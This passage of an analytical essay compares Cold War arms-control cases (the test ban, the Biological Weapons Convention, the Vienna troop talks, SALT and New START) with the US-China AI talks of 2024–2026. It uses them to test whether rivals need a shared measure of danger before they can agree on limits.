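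The governments therefore agreed on where the danger came from and roughly how much strontium there was, but not on an estimate of the deaths.

They could also check the ban from home, by sampling the air for debris as American aircraft had in 1949. Underground explosions were harder to check, and the dispute over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven was partly a misunderstanding. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev believed he had met the American terms, and then found the Americans asking for more.

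Splitting the difference at five inspections might not have helped. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and that every inspection was an opportunity for espionage. Once the two sides had dropped underground tests from the treaty, the negotiators in Moscow finished in less than two weeks.

The treaty had a limited effect on the arms race. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place underground after it was signed, and both superpowers kept developing new warheads. Other motives help explain why they signed. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, both countries had just completed large series of tests, and Kennedy hoped a ban would hinder China's bomb programme. Still, none of the three signatories tested in the atmosphere again, although some underground explosions leaked radioactive material across borders.

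The test ban supports premise 3 if the premise requires only that rivals fear the same thing for the same reason, but it is a counterexample if the premise requires a common measure of how large the danger is. The limit of zero helped, since it is about as obvious a focal point as negotiators can find. It also helped that each side could see whether the other was complying.

Scientists later made progress on the part that the treaty left out. Daley describes how the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 then adopted. Joint technical work can therefore come before political agreement, but two decades is a discouraging timetable for AI, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force.

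### The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Like the test ban, it sets the limit at zero and has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

President Nixon renounced US biological weapons in November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same or to say what it had. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that acted slowly and depended on the weather, especially for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. They also didn't want poorer states to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. So one government held back without an agreed count or a shared threat assessment. But this is weak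 evidence about AI, because the United States gave up weapons it did not much want, while it and China both want advanced AI very much.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The programme included Biopreparat, an organisation created in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. As in the example of two governments that each think the other complacent, a mistaken belief about the rival was enough to make cheating seem sensible.

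In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the outbreak in 1992. American and Russian researchers then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

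In Myerson's two-meeting game, a player gains by cheating unless the victim is more than two-thirds likely to notice. The Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades, and even an outbreak that killed dozens of people did not prove it.

Inspectors might not have solved this, given how hard biotechnology is to monitor. Daley adds that later negotiations over a verification system also failed for ordinary political reasons, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

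The comparison with the test ban is still useful because the same two superpowers signed both treaties within nine years, and neither treaty required weapons counts or inspections. Both countries kept the ban on atmospheric tests, which each could observe from outside, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on germ weapons, where nobody could observe violations. The test ban also left underground testing as a legal substitute, while the Soviet generals who wanted germ weapons had no legal way to get them.

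### The Vienna troop talks

In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their armies in Central Europe. Both sides eventually accepted a goal of about 700,000 ground troops each, but they never agreed on how many the Pact already had. The table gives figures for January 1976 from Brady (1981), *Negotiating European Security*. Some of NATO's estimates are calculated from the gaps she reports.

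| | Warsaw Pact's figures | NATO's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pact ground troops | 805,000 | over 960,000 |
| Pact air force personnel | 182,300 | 200,000 |
| Ground troops the Pact would have to cut | 105,000 | over 260,000 |

NATO had about 791,000 ground troops in the area by its own count, so it would have had to cut 91,000. By the Pact's figures, the two alliances were nearly level and would have made similar cuts, but by NATO's figures, the Pact would have had to cut almost three times as many troops as NATO.

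The gap changed little. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, it was again about 150,000. By January 1986 it was about 180,000, according to *Soviets and US*, a Christian Science Monitor article by Jonathan Dean, who had earlier led the American delegation.

Different definitions may explain some of the discrepancy. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do, so a uniformed soldier who worked on building sites might appear only in NATO's total. NATO asked for figures for each division to find the source of the discrepancy. The Pact refused, arguing that this was a way to collect intelligence, and NATO couldn't promise that more detail would end the dispute. Dean suggests that Soviet divisions in East Germany may also have had fewer men than Western intelligence estimated, in which case Soviet secrecy made the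 Soviet army look more threatening than it was.

The dispute affected what each side stood to gain. The Pact first proposed that both alliances cut their forces by about 17 per cent. This would have left it with about 12,000 more ground troops than NATO by its own figures, but about 140,000 more by NATO's estimates. A Western government that wrongly accepted the Pact's data would have given up part of its defence, so it had good reason to insist on settling the figures first.

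But the alliances had many other reasons not to agree. Brady writes that nobody who prepared the talks expected early or significant reductions. Senator Mike Mansfield was campaigning to bring American troops home, and the Nixon administration wanted the talks so that it could call those troops bargaining chips. The Soviet Union took part in exchange for a conference on European security, which it wanted more. The Pact also pressed for a separate ceiling on each country's forces, mainly to restrain the West German army, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. NATO wanted observers at military exercises on Soviet territory, which the Pact considered outside the scope of the talks.

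In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand for prior agreement on the data. It proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, after which inspectors would count those who remained. In May 1987 the two sides were still "wide apart" on verification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna*, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. This suggests that the data dispute was not the main obstacle.

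This is an imperfect test. Dean thought NATO was asking for too many inspections over too long a period, so part of the argument over data may have become an argument over inspections. By 1987 the alliances were also preparing for broader talks, which gave them less reason to save the old ones.

Those broader talks produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in November 1990. The history on the FAS website credits Mikhail Gorbachev with changing the course of the negotiations. He conceded that NATO might reasonably find the larger Soviet forces threatening, and he accepted that the side with more should cut more, under on-site inspection. The treaty limited tanks, artillery and other large weapons, which are easier to count than soldiers. The negotiators couldn't agree on troop numbers in time, so they covered them in a separate document in 1992.

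Even this treaty began with a dispute over data. The Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered, and then tried to exempt some army equipment by assigning it to the navy. The other parties objected, and the governments settled the matter within months.

The troop count was probably a real obstacle that both alliances also found convenient. They got around it once Gorbachev wanted an agreement and accepted unequal cuts. This gives some support to premise 3, because his concession was about the danger and brought the two sides' views of the threat closer before they had a common table of forces.

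### Warheads under SALT, and the end of New START

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers in 1972, but both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles. The SALT II data list 1,046 American launchers for MIRVed missiles. These could hold about 6,600 warheads, with three on each of the 550 Minuteman IIIs and up to ten on each of the 496 Poseidons, compared with 1,046 if each missile had carried only one.

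The growth continued after 1979. The table compares the SALT II launcher data, and the Pentagon's public warhead figures from the same winter, with the data the two governments compiled for START I.

| | 1978–79 | September 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| American launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,246 |
| American warheads | 9,200 | 10,563 |
| Soviet launchers and bombers | 2,504 | 2,500 |
| Soviet warheads | 5,000 | 10,271 |

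The Soviet Union roughly doubled its warheads while its total of launchers and bombers fell by four. The true increases may have been larger, because the 1990 figures follow START I's rules, which undercounted the weapons on bombers.

Both governments had understood this problem before SALT I. In 1970 each proposed a ban on MIRVs that the other was bound to reject. The American version required on-site inspection and prohibited flight tests, which the United States had already carried out and the Soviet Union had not. The Soviet version prohibited production and deployment but allowed tests, so the Soviet Union could have caught up. It also gave the Americans no way to check what Soviet factories were making. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

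An agreed launcher count may have encouraged MIRVs, since a country that can't add launchers has more reason to put several warheads on each one. That can't be the main explanation for MIRVs, because the American programme was well under way before SALT I. The count did restrain what it covered. Soviet ICBM launchers multiplied in the late 1960s, but the total of Soviet launchers and bombers hardly changed between 1978 and 1990. The case therefore fits the game with a countable limit fairly well. Rivals can hold each other to a number, but this makes them safer only if the number limits something that matters enough.

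Under New START, Russia and the United States counted their deployed warheads very precisely. In September 2022, the last time both countries' totals appeared, Russia declared 1,549, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says the two main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might not be sufficient, given China's nuclear build-up.

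Neither reason was a disagreement over the number of Russian warheads. Relations between the two countries broke down first, and the flow of data stopped as a result, so the count depended on political will more than the reverse. China was also outside the treaty, so rough equality with Russia did not reassure American planners who were thinking about fighting both countries. The treaty's expiry ended a legal limit but doesn't by itself show that either the United States or Russia has exceeded it.

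### American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI without agreeing on any measure of it. When their officials first held talks in 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until 2026, as The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes. In May, during President Trump's visit to China, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

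Xi's visit to Washington in September produced something more definite. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
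| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts match almost word for word except in their name for the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters for talks but could matter a great deal in a treaty, since a rule about superintelligence in the usual sense might not apply to any existing model.

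The leaders also differed in emphasis. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), AI "must be kept under human control" and the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be a small start on shared methods of measurement, although exchanging practices is much easier than accepting each other's results.

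Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules but not to a bilateral arrangement, but he may have been using "rules" loosely.

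Bessent described an understanding on military AI in a television interview that day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, quotes him as saying in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules are quite different, since a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

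### What Washington and Beijing left open

None of this limits what either country may build. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make accidental escalation less likely by reducing secrecy and improving communication between rivals. The two governments have not announced a cap on training, a common list of data centres or a test that both would run.

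They haven't published a threshold for alerts either. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hotline can work with a vague threshold. The June 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow said only that it was for use "in time of emergency", and left leaders to judge what counted as one. But an alert system is also supposed to reassure a government when no alert arrives, and the threshold matters for that. Suppose American officials put the chance of a serious AI incident in China in a given month at 20 per cent. A month of silence lowers their estimate to about 2 per cent if China reports nine in ten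 such incidents, but only to 11 per cent if it reports half. Without an agreed threshold, they wouldn't know which reporting rate to assume, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with American silence.

The rule on human involvement in military decisions would be even harder to check, because it concerns software and procedures inside a rival's armed forces. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is still technically involved. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, which is also hard to check, the rule is more likely to hold if each side wants it anyway, and generals have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

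Many American opponents of AI limits argue that Beijing would cheat. They can point to the White House's accusation, reported by The Star, that Chinese entities have made "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Stealing technology is not the same as breaking a treaty, but it does reduce trust. The Soviet germ programme supports their view more strongly, because it shows that a rival may sign a ban and secretly violate it for years. The Soviet Union complied much better with limits on launchers, which satellites could check. The fear of cheating is therefore a good reason to prefer limits that outsiders can verify, rather than to reject limits altogether. China could raise the same objection, since most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and American companies don't publish everything they are training.

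The two governments seem to agree on the direction of some dangers. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts describe out-of-control AI and AI-assisted terrorism as threats to both countries, but disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Sarah Kreps says there that both sides want to avoid one, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because each values AI as a means of competing. The companies face the same conflict. In the September statement announcing his company's slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

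So far this case is compatible with premise 3, since the two governments have neither a shared measure nor any real limits. But it doesn't show that the lack of a shared measure is why there are no real limits. Trump has given a different reason, that he wants to stay ahead, and he would presumably still want that if both governments saw the danger the same way. He and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

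### The cases side by side

| Case | What the rivals agreed on | Outcome | What it suggests about premise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | The source of the danger and the amount of fallout, but not the deaths | Atmospheric tests ended; underground tests continued | Rivals don't need an agreed size if they can see compliance |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | That such weapons should be illegal | The United States complied; the Soviet Union secretly cheated | Signing needs no count, but compliance may need monitoring |
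| Vienna talks, 1973–1989 | A common ceiling, but not the starting number | No treaty | A disputed count can block a deal, or excuse the lack of one |
| SALT and New START | The number of launchers, and later of warheads | Launchers levelled off while warheads grew; New START lapsed | An agreed count is not enough |
| AI talks, 2024–2026 | Some common dangers and the need for human control | Talks and an alert channel, with no limits | Too early to tell |

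These cases are well documented and support different conclusions, but they are not a random sample, so the proportion of successes among them does not show how often restraint works. Four of the five come largely from one rivalry. The selection omits cases in which two governments quietly held back without negotiating, because these leave few records. It also omits dangers that rivals recognised but never discussed. Judging the outcomes takes some discretion, and someone who cared mainly about the arms race could fairly list the test ban as a failure.

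Premise 3 is that agreement is necessary, so one clear exception is enough to refute it, however the cases were selected. The test ban is such an exception if "agreement" means a common estimate of the harm. But five selected cases can't show how often rivals restrain themselves without a common estimate, or whether they could do so when they have to give up something as valuable to them as advanced AI.
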